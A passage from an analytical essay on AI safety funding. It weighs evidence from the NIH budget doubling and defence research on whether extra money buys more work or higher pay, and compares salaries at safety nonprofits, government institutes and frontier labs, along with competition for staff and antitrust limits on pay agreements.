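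Much of the rest went into larger grants. The table tracks new awards of the R01, NIH's main grant for individual researchers and their teams, using Freeman and Van Reenen's figures.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the number of new NIH awards rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent, so spending on new grants doubled. Judging NIH's success by dollars awarded would therefore overstate the growth in funded projects. The price index implies that research costs rose by roughly 20 per cent over those six years, so the average grant could still buy about 30 per cent more. These figures don't show whether the larger grants paid for extra assistants and better equipment or for higher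 salaries.

It is harder to tell whether the doubling produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite Sachs, who found that biomedical publications from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that a grant had only a small effect on how much they published. Nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the doubling, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that a more gradual increase would probably have done more for scientific output.

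A later, unexpected increase in NIH funding, after the 2008 financial crisis, allows a more direct comparison. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* reports that Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared research funded by this increase with research funded from the normal NIH budget. The extra research had outcomes 7 to 43 per cent worse, depending on the measure. Funders usually pick the most promising proposals first, so extra money can buy less valuable work even when the price of a researcher's time has not changed.

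### When the money stopped growing

NIH's budget grew by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, then stopped growing. By 2007 inflation in research costs had cut its purchasing power by 10.9 per cent from the 2004 peak. Researchers who had joined or expanded laboratories during the boom had to compete for fewer grants, and many sent in more proposals to improve their chances. Proposals for new R01 projects rose by 18 per cent between 2003 and 2006 while awards fell by 20 per cent. Writing and reviewing those extra proposals took time that scientists could have spent on research.

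Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a simple equation for the number of scientists:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here K is the number of scientists at work in a given year, I is the number who join that year, and δ is the share who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year, so 50 newcomers a year keep it the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years, it needs about 160 newcomers a year. After that it needs only 75 a year to stay at 1,500, so more than half of the openings for newcomers disappear. If the field took ten years to reach 1,500, it would need about 112 a year, and openings would later fall by only a third.

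Rapid growth also disrupts the work of existing staff. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one, because existing staff have to recruit and train everyone at the same time. If disruption grows with the square of the number of people hired, adding 50 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding ten a year for five years. A price index would record little of this, because the disruption mainly takes up the time of people whose salaries have not changed.

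### Why the results differ

Goolsbee's findings differ from those of Moretti and colleagues partly because he measured pay by occupation and they measured employment by industry. When the government wants more aeronautical engineers, employers can train new ones, bring them from abroad or outbid one another for existing ones. But an industry can hire electrical engineers from other industries without raising their pay much, so both results can be right. If the researchers who join a favoured industry have left another one, however, the country may be doing little extra research.

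Higher research spending may raise pay less now than it did in Goolsbee's data, which end in 1994. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that it has since become more likely to draw scientists from overseas, which would hold pay down.

Crowding in may also fade with time. Moretti and colleagues measured private spending one year after public funding changed, while *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) followed the effects of US budget decisions for up to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private R&D rose after an increase in defence research funding, but the rise reversed in the longer run. Increases in nondefence research funding raised private R&D only a little but also led to more researchers and more doctorates in science and engineering. This fits the idea that higher budgets mainly raise prices at first and bring in more people later, although the study did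 not test pay directly.

The next table roughly compares the studies that bear on prices by the share of spending growth that went into higher prices. It also shows what would happen to a budget that doubled if the same share applied.

| Evidence | Share going into prices | Prices if spending doubles | Work if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee, if usual estimates are 50% too high | 33% | +26% | +59% |
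| Goolsbee, if usual estimates are 30% too high | 23% | +17% | +70% |
| Wolff and Reinthaler, in Thomson and Jensen | 17% | +12% | +78% |
| NIH doubling, in Freeman and Van Reenen | 10% | +7% | +86% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Wolff and Reinthaler figure assumes that none of the extra spending went on equipment, and the NIH figure counts the whole rise in research costs above consumer inflation, whatever caused it. Still, in every row a doubled budget buys at least 50% more work, which is far from the extreme case in which all the new money goes into higher prices.

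### How much of this applies to AI safety?

AI safety is small, so it should find it easier to hire software engineers than biomedicine or the defence industry found it to hire researchers. It can draw engineers from the rest of the technology sector, much as a growing industry in Moretti and colleagues' data could hire from other industries. NIH had no comparable outside pool of biologists in the United States, but its measured costs still rose only modestly.

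Experienced research leads are harder to add quickly. Biomedicine could add postdocs quickly during the doubling of NIH's budget, but the number of people running laboratories hardly changed. One reason is that scientists took a long time to reach that stage. Researchers who won their first R01 grant in 2005 were nearly 43 on average. AI safety is a younger field and its leads need not wait that long, but few people have spent years preparing to lead safety research. For these hires, Goolsbee's defence physicists are probably a better guide than NIH's postdocs, and a third or more of new money could go into higher pay.

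AI safety funding may also grow much faster than funding did in any of these fields. NIH's budget doubled over five years, or about 15 per cent a year, which Freeman and Van Reenen thought was too fast. Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, before the Anthropic listing. NIH also had established expert panels, which kept the success rate for new proposals at about 24 per cent as applications grew. AI safety has only a few dozen grantmakers, so donors who want to move quickly may back weaker projects or give larger grants to organisations they already know.

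Crowding in is less likely to produce extra work in AI safety than it was in the defence industry. The companies in Moretti and colleagues' data had their own research budgets and could expand them when public money paid for a laboratory or produced a useful discovery. Most safety nonprofits depend on donors and have little other income to add. A grant could still lead a frontier lab to spend more on safety, for example if the nonprofit developed a method that the lab wanted to build on, but none of these studies looked at nonprofits in that position.

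AI safety could also repeat what happened to biomedicine after 2003, when NIH's budget stopped growing, which was enough to leave many young scientists without grants. Donations that depend on the share prices of one or two AI companies could fall sharply within a year. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that research institutions put part of each grant in a stabilisation fund to support researchers when funding levels off. A safety organisation could do the same with part of a large donation, which would also slow its hiring while the money was coming in.

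## What do safety nonprofits pay, compared with frontier labs?

No government household survey tracks pay in AI safety the way the one Goolsbee used tracked pay for physicists and engineers. The evidence comes instead from the tax returns of US nonprofits, which show salaries from a few years ago, and from job adverts, which show what employers are offering now.

### Pay in tax returns

US nonprofits must file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. It lists the pay of directors, officers and key employees, and of the five best-paid other staff who earn more than $100,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, collected these figures for many AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023, while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. He concluded that their staff were highly paid. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000.

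Organisations of similar size paid very different amounts for equivalent jobs. Kidd gave the example of Redwood Research and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. He suspected the difference was mainly due to funding, although inconsistent pay policies may also have contributed. If he is right, donors were already affecting some salaries well before the Anthropic listing.

The $178,000 figure is a mode, and the typical employee in the data probably earned more. Kidd thought pay roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high earners. The median of such a distribution is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), where σ measures how spread out pay is on a logarithmic scale. If σ were 0.4, the median would be about $209,000.

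These returns leave out most lower-paid staff. A nonprofit with 50 employees might name only five of them besides its leaders. Kidd did not think this affected the yearly medians much, because the pay he could see fitted the lognormal curve well. But that fit is weak evidence of what the missing employees earn.

This also makes the returns a poor guide to pay rises in a growing field. Suppose an organisation's salaries are spread evenly between $100,000 and $200,000. With ten employees, the five best-paid earn about $173,000 on average. If it grows to 50 with the same spread, the top five earn about $194,000 on average. Reported pay would rise by 12 per cent without anyone getting a raise.

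The returns also appear late, since a nonprofit with an extension can file in November for the previous calendar year. Kidd's data end before Coefficient Giving's large increase in technical grants and before the labs' most expensive hiring. Government institutes and organisations outside the United States don't file these returns.

### Pay in job adverts

Job adverts are more current and cover more kinds of employer. METR (2026) offers one wide salary range for most of its researchers, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offers a higher one for people who will investigate incidents inside the labs. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* and *Research Scientist* advertise jobs that people can do in Berkeley or remotely from most countries. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* is a job board page that lists Redwood's salaries. *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* is an advert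 from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

Two government bodies also hire safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the EU AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) compare the two bodies' pay for senior technical staff with pay in AI companies' European offices. They argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments are struggling to provide.

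For the labs, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives the salary for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) gives the British equivalent. Neither salary includes equity (shares or options). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates total compensation, which adds bonuses and the yearly value of equity.

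| Post | Place and date | Pay per year | Kind of pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | Berkeley, June 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | Base salary | METR |
| METR, cyberforensics | Berkeley, August 2026 | $402,000–579,000 | Salary | METR |
| Redwood Research, researcher | San Francisco Bay Area, November 2026 | $350,000–850,000 | Not stated | 80,000 Hours |
| Transluce, researcher or engineer | San Francisco, June 2026 | $250,000–500,000 | Salary | Transluce |
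| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | Berkeley or remote, June 2026 | $150,000–250,000 | Salary | *Senior Research Engineer* |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | Berkeley or remote, April 2026 | $120,000–190,000 | Salary | *Research Scientist* |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior technical | UK, March 2026 | $126,000–175,000 | Salary | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| EU AI Office, senior technical | EU, March 2026 | $52,000–109,000 | Salary | Gardhouse and colleagues |
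| AI companies, senior technical | European offices, March 2026 | $241,000–422,000 | Salary before equity | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | London, February 2026 | £250,000–270,000 | Salary before equity | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | San Francisco, March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 | Salary before equity | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, ordinary researcher | May 2026 | About $1 million | Total compensation, estimated | Epoch AI |

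METR, Redwood and Transluce now offer salaries close to Anthropic's, not counting equity. FAR.AI pays much less. It normally offers senior research engineers at most $250,000, while METR's range for technical staff starts at $286,000. Some of the difference reflects location, since FAR.AI hires worldwide and adjusts pay to where people live. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics to AI alignment, also hires remotely. In spring 2026 it was offering $80,000 to $200,000. The top of that range includes a 25 per cent bonus for people who work from one of its hubs.

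Government institutes pay even less. At $1.35 to the pound, Anthropic's London salaries start at about $338,000, nearly twice the top of the UK institute's range. A senior specialist at the EU AI Office earns less than half as much as the lowest-paid senior specialist in a company's European office, not counting the company's shares.

An advertised salary range doesn't show what people are paid. The range depends on how many levels of seniority the advert covers, and few new hires may get near the top. But METR is willing to pay "much higher than this stated range" for exceptional researchers, and FAR.AI also allows for pay above its range. Salaries also leave out some hiring costs. In December 2025, METR offered a $21,000 bonus for referring a candidate for its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role.

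### Why labs pay so much

Epoch AI puts an ordinary frontier-lab researcher's total compensation at around $1 million a year and a superstar's at over $30 million. A postdoc earns about $50,000. These are rough estimates. The $1 million figure comes from Levels.fyi, a pay-data website, and covers OpenAI researchers at two grades, L4 and L5. The superstar figure comes from news reports.

Epoch AI argues that the best researchers need not be vastly better than the rest to earn far more, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small difference in ability can produce a large difference in pay if one person's work reaches a big market and employers can't replace quality with quantity. Actors meet both conditions, and an American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors. The same ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers, who meet neither condition.

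An AI researcher who is only slightly better than the next candidate could be worth an enormous salary, because so many people use the same few models. ChatGPT has almost a billion users. If the better researcher raised OpenAI's revenue by ten cents per user per year, that would add nearly $100 million a year.

Hiring two very good researchers instead of one superstar may not help, because labs have limited computing power. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding a second very good researcher does not help much, since both may find the same two insights.

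Competition between the labs raises pay further. They seem to be racing to automate huge amounts of human work, and if the winner stands to gain trillions of dollars a year, even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a lot. Epoch AI suggests that this could push pay beyond the level that benefits society, much as financial traders spend heavily to trade a fraction of a second faster. Top researchers also earn more because they know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and because many of them manage teams. Epoch AI says nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality, so it can't tell how much of the pay gap each cause explains.

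Some of this reasoning applies to safety research too. If a nonprofit finds a better way to detect deception by AI models, every lab can use it, so a slightly better research lead could be worth a great deal to the world. But the nonprofit usually earns nothing from this and can pay only what donors provide, which has so far kept nonprofits out of bidding wars for the best people. Donors with billions could change this, and they might be right to fund very high salaries for a few people, though such salaries would be harder to justify for ordinary staff.

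### Meta's offers

The highest offers became public in 2025, when Meta was hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a summary of press reports from DeepLearning.AI, repeats Wired's claim that Mark Zuckerberg had hired AI executives for as much as $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesman called such statements false and said the company's pay packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, would get $200 million over several years.

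The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to Wired, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that some new hires had received $100 million offers, but as total compensation rather than signing bonuses. He also said that the company was paying a premium for "a small number of leadership roles".

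Much of this pay was in Meta shares. According to Bloomberg, the grants usually depended on performance and could take longer than the standard four years to vest, so an employee who left early might lose part of the package. A headline figure of $300 million therefore overstates what a recruit could count on.

Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies, including ten from OpenAI. They were a tiny share of the profession, but rivals responded by raising pay more widely. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that executives were "recalibrating" compensation. OpenAI's pay in shares had already grown more than fivefold the year before, to $4.4 billion, according to The Information. That was about 15 times what donors now give to AI safety each year.

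The estimate of $1 million is a better comparison than the $100 million offers, because nonprofits rarely compete for the people who receive those offers. They are much more likely to lose an engineer to an ordinary lab job.

### A nonprofit salary against a lab's total compensation

A researcher offered the middle of each organisation's advertised salary range would earn $394,000 at METR and $425,000 at Anthropic. On salary alone, the researcher would earn only 7 per cent less at METR.

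Equity makes the pay gap much larger. If total compensation at Anthropic is about $1 million a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the equity is worth $575,000 a year. METR would then pay 39 per cent of what Anthropic does, and a researcher who chose METR would give up about $2.4 million over four years. Anthropic's actual total could be higher or lower.

The comparison also changes with Anthropic's share price, because companies usually grant a fixed number of shares when they hire someone.

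| What happens to the $575,000 of equity | Anthropic total | METR salary as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, comparing salaries only | $425,000 | 93% |
| Halves in value | $713,000 | 55% |
| Keeps its value | $1,000,000 | 39% |
| Doubles in value | $1,575,000 | 25% |

Before Anthropic's listing, staff could sell their shares only when the company arranged it, so a cautious person might have valued them well below their official price. Now that the shares trade publicly, they are closer to cash for anyone who is free to sell.

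METR's benefits do little to close the pay gap with frontier labs. METR matches staff pension contributions up to 8 per cent of salary, according to its *Careers* page, and provides meals, relocation money and 21 weeks of parental leave. In 2024, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* listing offered a 4 per cent pension match and otherwise similar benefits.

People who want to give money away may have an even stronger reason to stay at the lab. Under the terms in that 2024 advert, employees could donate up to half of their equity grant and Anthropic would add three times as much. If a researcher with $575,000 of equity a year gave away $287,500, Anthropic would add $862,500. The total of $1.15 million is nearly enough to pay three researchers at METR. With the one-to-one match that Anthropic gives newer staff, the total would be $575,000, still more than one METR salary. So even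 a researcher who doesn't care about personal wealth might reasonably decide that leaving the lab would do less good.

### Is it labs or donors who push up nonprofit pay?

If labs are pushing up nonprofit salaries, those salaries should follow lab salaries, whatever happens to donations. If donors are pushing them up, salaries should rise most at the organisations that receive the most money, including for jobs that have little to do with frontier AI. The next table lists METR's and Anthropic's adverts for researchers in date order. Each date is when the advert was online, and it may have been posted earlier.

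| Date | Employer and post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic, alignment engineer | $280,000–600,000 |
| May 2024 | METR, research engineer | $180,000–420,000 |
| April 2025 | METR, research engineer or scientist | $158,000–276,000 |
| November 2025 | METR, senior researcher | $258,000–451,000 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, alignment researcher | $315,000–340,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 |
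| May 2026 | METR, technical staff | $258,000–341,000 |
| June 2026 | METR, technical staff | $286,000–503,000 |

The last four rows suggest that METR's salaries follow Anthropic's. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic raised the bottom of its salary range by 11 per cent and the top by 47 per cent. Between May and June, METR raised the bottom of its own range by 11 per cent and the top by 48 per cent. The two employers' maximum salaries were within 1 per cent of each other before Anthropic's raise and again after METR's.

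The 11 per cent rise at the bottom of METR's range is a better guide to its pay rises than the 48 per cent figure, which is misleading. By June, METR had merged several adverts into one, including its advert for people who lead research teams, so the higher maximum may partly cover more senior jobs. METR was already offering some researchers up to $450,000 in March. The 11 per cent rise is also close to the 12 per cent difference between the new maximum and the November 2025 maximum for senior researchers. METR was still using the new range in August, when it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

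METR compares its pay with that of the labs. Its advert for expressions of interest, first posted in 2023, offers pay "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". By November 2026, it was offering "base salaries competitive with top AI labs". Redwood may also compare its pay with the labs', since its range of $350,000 to $850,000 is identical to one that Anthropic has advertised for research on its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models.

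METR is also a useful test because it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so pledges from Anthropic's founders can't have paid for its raises. Safety donors can't have had much to do with the rise in Anthropic's salaries in early 2026, because their yearly giving is a tiny fraction of what the labs spend on wages.

Lab pay does not fully explain nonprofit salaries, though. OpenAI's pay in shares rose more than fivefold in 2024, yet METR's salaries in April 2025 were no higher than a year earlier. METR's November 2025 advert listed higher salaries. By then Meta had made its offers, but Coefficient had also more than tripled its technical safety grants, so the timing fits both explanations. The November advert was also for senior staff, so some of the apparent increase may reflect seniority rather than a raise.

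METR has also narrowed its pay gap with Anthropic, which it could not have done without more income or fewer staff. The bottom of METR's salary range rose from 64 per cent of Anthropic's in spring 2024 to 82 per cent by mid-2026. If METR had only matched Anthropic's 25 per cent increase over that time, its lowest salary would have risen from $180,000 to $225,000. It rose to $286,000 instead, so more than half of the increase went towards narrowing the gap.

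That doesn't mean donors caused half of the increase. METR may have had to raise pay because lab shares had become so valuable that its old salaries no longer attracted anyone. The result also depends on which job adverts one compares, and would be very different if the comparison started in April 2025.

FAR.AI is stronger evidence that a nonprofit's own budget affects what it pays. It has more than 30 staff and works in the same field as Redwood, but its salaries are a fraction of Redwood's. If lab pay forced nonprofits to pay high salaries, FAR.AI could not hire anyone at these rates. Kidd found a similar gap between the two organisations in data ending in 2023, so the gap isn't just a delay in adjusting to the latest lab offers.

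Some safety nonprofits also offer high salaries to support staff. Redwood is offering $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT administrator and will consider candidates with only one year's experience, according to 80,000 Hours. FAR.AI normally offers a senior research engineer at most $250,000. Redwood also offers $200,000 to $250,000 for someone to lead its people operations, and METR offered $275,000 to $315,000 for a *Head of People* in 2024. Many kinds of employer need IT administrators and personnel managers, so the superstar effect can't account for these salaries.

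A nonprofit may pay its support staff more because it has the money and wants to treat everyone fairly. Lokshin and Mohnen's study found that Dutch firms similarly shared research subsidies with their workers. Labs could also contribute, because they hire support staff in the same expensive area and a safety organisation's IT work may involve protecting sensitive information. But donors who see such salaries have good reason to ask whether a cheaper candidate would do the job as well.

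Pay at the labs probably explains most of the rise in technical pay at METR and Redwood, because the labs are so much larger and METR's salaries appear to follow theirs. Donors affect how much of the remaining gap a nonprofit can close. This matters for the new money from AI company shares, since even the best-paying nonprofits still pay far less than the labs once equity is included. If METR doubled its spending on researchers and raised their pay to match the labs' estimated $1 million in total compensation, it would employ 21 per cent fewer researchers. With the same budget and its present salaries, it would employ twice as many as it does now, provided it could find enough people willing to accept those salaries.

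## Do safety organisations bid against one another for the same people?

Safety nonprofits that raise pay to compete with frontier labs may also be competing with one another. Hiring someone from an unrelated job adds a person to the field, but when one safety nonprofit hires from another, donors may pay more for the same number of people.

Suppose a researcher earns $240,000 at one safety nonprofit and a second hires her for $300,000, a 25 per cent raise. If her old employer leaves the post empty, the field spends $60,000 more a year to employ the same number of people, or $78,000 more if taxes and benefits add 30 per cent. Donors would have paid the same extra $60,000 if her old employer had matched the offer to keep her.

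Her old employer will probably want to replace her. It might hire from a third nonprofit, which then hires from a fourth. Suppose each of those moves also takes a raise from $240,000 to $300,000, and the fourth nonprofit hires someone from outside AI safety for $240,000. The field has gained one researcher, and its wage bill has risen by $420,000. If the second nonprofit had hired the outsider instead, the wage bill would have risen by $240,000.

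The moves can still be worthwhile if people do better work in their new jobs. The first pays for itself if the researcher's work is worth at least $60,000 a year more at her new employer. But that employer has little reason to check whether it is, because it compares her with the other candidates for the post, and the nonprofit she left bears the loss.

### The argument that nonprofits overpay

Much of the money for AI safety comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. During an earlier rise in EA funding, one member argued that the movement's organisations were overpaying their staff. The member reasoned that a person's work at these organisations can be worth far more to the world than that person could earn elsewhere, so employers competing to hire them may base their offers on the value of the work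 when a much lower salary would have been enough.

Suppose a researcher would accept a salary of $150,000 and her work is worth $1 million a year to either of two nonprofits. If only one of them wanted her, it could hire her for $150,000. If both want her, each gains by outbidding the other at any salary below $1 million, even though both would be better off if neither had started bidding. Their budgets may therefore be the only limit on what they offer.

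The critic thought that even matching what other employers pay could be too much, because these jobs also offer meaningful work, like-minded colleagues and status in the movement. Salaries had once stayed low because organisations had little money and the movement expected people to make sacrifices. As funding grew, only that expectation remained, and the critic thought it was failing. Rich organisations could then outbid new ones, for which a single good hire can matter most.

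If this kind of rivalry raised pay by 25 per cent across a field of 500 researchers earning $240,000 each, it would cost an extra $30 million a year. At the old salary, that money would pay for 125 more researchers.

### Could these people earn more elsewhere?

Some of the replies disputed that salaries were high. Many people at EA organisations could work in software or consulting, and a few commenters thought most of them would earn more there. One guessed that it was still fairly normal for people in some roles to earn less than half of what they could elsewhere. Another said that salaries were far below what organisations believed their staff's work was worth, which suggests that organisations had not bid salaries up very far.

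Both sides relied mainly on anecdotes. The critic cited an advert for an office manager at an EA office in New York at $85,000 to $100,000, which is 55 to 82 per cent above the average of about $55,000 on the pay website Glassdoor. One commenter accepted that some operations jobs pay above the market rate, but pointed out that an office manager at Google earns $85,000, that setting up a new office with little local help is harder than the usual job, and that the movement had been short of operations staff for more than five years. One job is not enough to show which comparison is right. The anonymous survey the critic suggested would be much better evidence. It would ask people which offers they had received, what they would have accepted and why they chose their job.

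Some commenters defended high pay, arguing that it presumably shows which jobs funders think matter most and so guides people to where they are most useful. But an organisation may also pay a lot because it manages money badly, struggles to recruit or belongs to a well-funded cause. One commenter took a very high salary as a sign that somebody else would fill the post, and preferred to work where the pay was lower.

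Staff may also donate part of their pay. If the researcher with the $60,000 raise gives away a tenth of it, $6,000 goes back to charity, though perhaps not to AI safety. Some people in the movement give half, which would be $30,000 here, but the critic expected most people to spend the bulk of a raise on themselves. Others replied that this spending can still help the employer, for instance if it pays for childcare or saves time that people then spend working.

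The disagreement is mostly about where the extra people come from. One commenter pointed out that donors might do better if employers stopped competing, provided that higher salaries only moved staff between EA organisations and people were about equally productive at each. But higher salaries may also bring in skilled people from outside, or move them to an organisation that can make much better use of them. The work lost by holding pay down could then be worth more than the money saved.

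### GiveWell and the people who stay

In 2026 the economist Seema Jayachandran raised a similar concern about the global health group GiveWell. She had the impression, which she called purely anecdotal, that GiveWell pays more than many of its peers. Higher pay could help if it attracts people who would otherwise work in business, or if GiveWell makes better use of its staff than other charities would. But she thought it could also cause "job lock", where people stay at GiveWell because leaving would mean a pay cut, even if they could do more good elsewhere.

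She knew of two recent cases in which a charity tried to hire someone who was keen on the job but already earned considerably more, one at GiveWell and the other at the Gates Foundation. Neither charity could match the salary, because the new hire would have earned more than their supervisor and many other people would then have needed raises. The charities had other candidates who were nearly as good, so they decided the first choice was not worth the total cost. Job lock therefore did limited harm in these two cases, since each charity lost only the difference between its first and second choices.

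GiveWell's defenders pointed to what its staff could earn in business. One commenter went through the careers of the best-paid people on its 2023 tax return and argued that most had taken large pay cuts. The chief executive, for example, had worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater, where the commenter thought someone with 20 years' experience would earn over $1 million. This persuaded a sceptic who runs a small charity in Uganda. The pay cut was least obvious for two people who had spent most of their careers in research at other charities, the sort of employee Jayachandran had in mind. Job lock depends on the job a person would take next, which may pay much less than the best-paid job they could get.

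A GiveWell employee said GiveWell compares its pay with pay at organisations that do similar work and hire similar people. Its written policy does not cover whether its salaries draw people away from employers where they would do more good.

### Funders can outpay the groups they fund

Some commenters thought the bigger problem was that funders pay more than their grantees. A former chief economist of the research organisation IDinsight, who also sits on the board of the research group Rethink Priorities, had seen talented people steadily leave both organisations for funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. He did not think anyone had planned this. Foundations have money to spare, while grantees have to raise theirs and worry that donors will see high salaries on their public tax returns. For example, the Bezos Family Foundation was offering a salary of $500,000 to $700,000 for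 a president to oversee about $150 million of grants a year. Jayachandran thought this was more than the head of an operating charity of that size usually earns.

He also found giving money away easier and more enjoyable than raising it, so he saw no reason why funders would need to pay more for equally good people. Another commenter added that funders offer safer jobs and often more prestige. If so, some candidates would choose the funder even at equal pay.

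Coefficient also checks its salaries against those of other foundations and jobs with similar responsibility. The comparison shows whether it pays more than other funders, but the pay gap between funders and grantees could persist even if every foundation paid the average. If Anthropic money creates several large new funders, they will need grantmakers who can judge safety research, and many of the people with that skill already work for safety organisations. A funder could award a nonprofit a grant and hire away the person who would have led the work.

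### How much of this applies to AI safety?

GiveWell is not an AI safety organisation, and its staff mostly have different skills. Safety researchers at nonprofits can often earn more at a frontier lab, so high nonprofit pay is less likely to be what keeps them from moving. It may still discourage them from joining a lab, and a donor could consider that money well spent.

Job lock is more likely between safety organisations that pay very different amounts. At advertised salaries, even the lowest-paid researcher at Redwood would normally lose at least $100,000 a year by becoming a senior research engineer at FAR.AI, however much better their work might be there. The concern also applies to operations staff and grantmakers, whose experience at one safety organisation is particularly useful to the others. Nobody has measured how often safety nonprofits hire from one another, so it is impossible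 to say how much of the rise in their pay comes from competition between them.

### Publishing where hires come from

Jayachandran mainly suggested that GiveWell and Coefficient publish figures on the jobs and salaries their employees had before joining and after leaving, and survey staff about which other jobs they considered. Safety nonprofits could do the same. The table shows why this would help, using a hypothetical nonprofit that hires ten researchers at $300,000 each. In this example, researchers who come from other safety nonprofits earned $240,000 there, and their old posts stay empty.

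| Hires from other safety nonprofits | Rise in the field's wage bill | Researchers added to the field | Cost per researcher added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $3.0 million | 10 | $300,000 |
| 5 of 10 | $1.8 million | 5 | $360,000 |
| 8 of 10 | $1.1 million | 2 | $540,000 |
| 10 of 10 | $0.6 million | 0 | No one added |

All four cases look the same in the nonprofit's accounts. A funder could tell them apart by asking grant applicants where their last ten hires had worked before. Previous jobs are an imperfect guide, since someone who came from another safety nonprofit might have been about to leave the field. Asking those hires what they would otherwise have done helps, although they may not know or may not want to say.

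Severance pay could make it easier to leave. Sam Anschell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told Jayachandran in a reply that the organisation had begun offering a modest payment to staff who leave voluntarily, partly to reduce job lock. Several colleagues had since left for lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits, but he could not say whether more would have left if Coefficient paid less.

A single severance payment covers only part of a lasting pay cut. If someone earning $240,000 received three months' salary and moved to a job paying $180,000, the $60,000 payment would make up the difference for one year before tax. After that, they would live on the lower salary alone. Severance is therefore most useful for people who need time to adjust or want to try a risky new project.

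### Why employers cannot simply agree on a pay scale

The critic's preferred solution was a common salary formula, set either by grantmakers or by the organisations themselves. Employers in the United States who agreed on one could be committing a crime, because antitrust laws protect competition between employers as well as between sellers. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws.

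The DOJ and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) count an agreement on a pay range, a ceiling or a benchmark for calculating wages as wage-fixing, even if nobody agrees on an exact salary. This applies even if the agreement is unwritten or made through a go-between. The same rules cover promises not to recruit each other's staff. If the directors of two safety nonprofits agreed over lunch to pay no researcher more than $300,000, or to stop approaching each other's researchers, they could face criminal charges.

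Charitable status does not make an agreement to limit pay legal. The DOJ and FTC considered nearly this situation in their *Antitrust Guidance for Human Resource Professionals* (2016), which the 2025 guidelines replaced. In their example, a nonprofit wants to limit raises so that it can serve more people, but fears losing staff to other nonprofits, so it thinks of asking them to limit raises too. The agencies said that such an agreement would probably be illegal, that "a desire to cut costs is not a defense", and that hiring a shared consultant to set the pay scale would not protect anyone.

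Courts treat a plain agreement to fix wages as illegal in itself, so prosecutors do not have to show that it lowered anyone's pay. Some members of the EA movement thought that their organisations employ too few people to affect the market. That may be true for most jobs, for the same reason that a small safety field can hire engineers without raising their pay much, but it would not make such an agreement legal. The agencies make an exception for limits that are reasonably necessary to a wider collaboration, such as a joint venture, which are examined more closely instead of being treated as automatically illegal.

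The 2025 guidelines are not law, and their status is uncertain. The agencies issued them days before the change of president, over the objections of the FTC's two Republican commissioners. In January 2026 the law firm WSGR noted that nobody had formally withdrawn them, but advised firms to focus more on what the agencies do under President Trump. The agencies have remained strict on wage-fixing. In April 2025 DOJ won its first guilty verdict in a criminal labour-market case, against Eduardo Lopez, who had conspired with other employers to hold down the pay of home nurses in Las Vegas. He received 40 months in custody and a $550,000 fine, although DOJ's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud* reports that he was also convicted of hiding the investigation from the buyer of his company.

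The basic rule is also much older than the guidelines. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Worker Welfare*, traces it to 1926, when the Supreme Court condemned an agreement between shipowners to limit seamen's wages. Courts have since applied it to colleges that restricted the pay of assistant basketball coaches.

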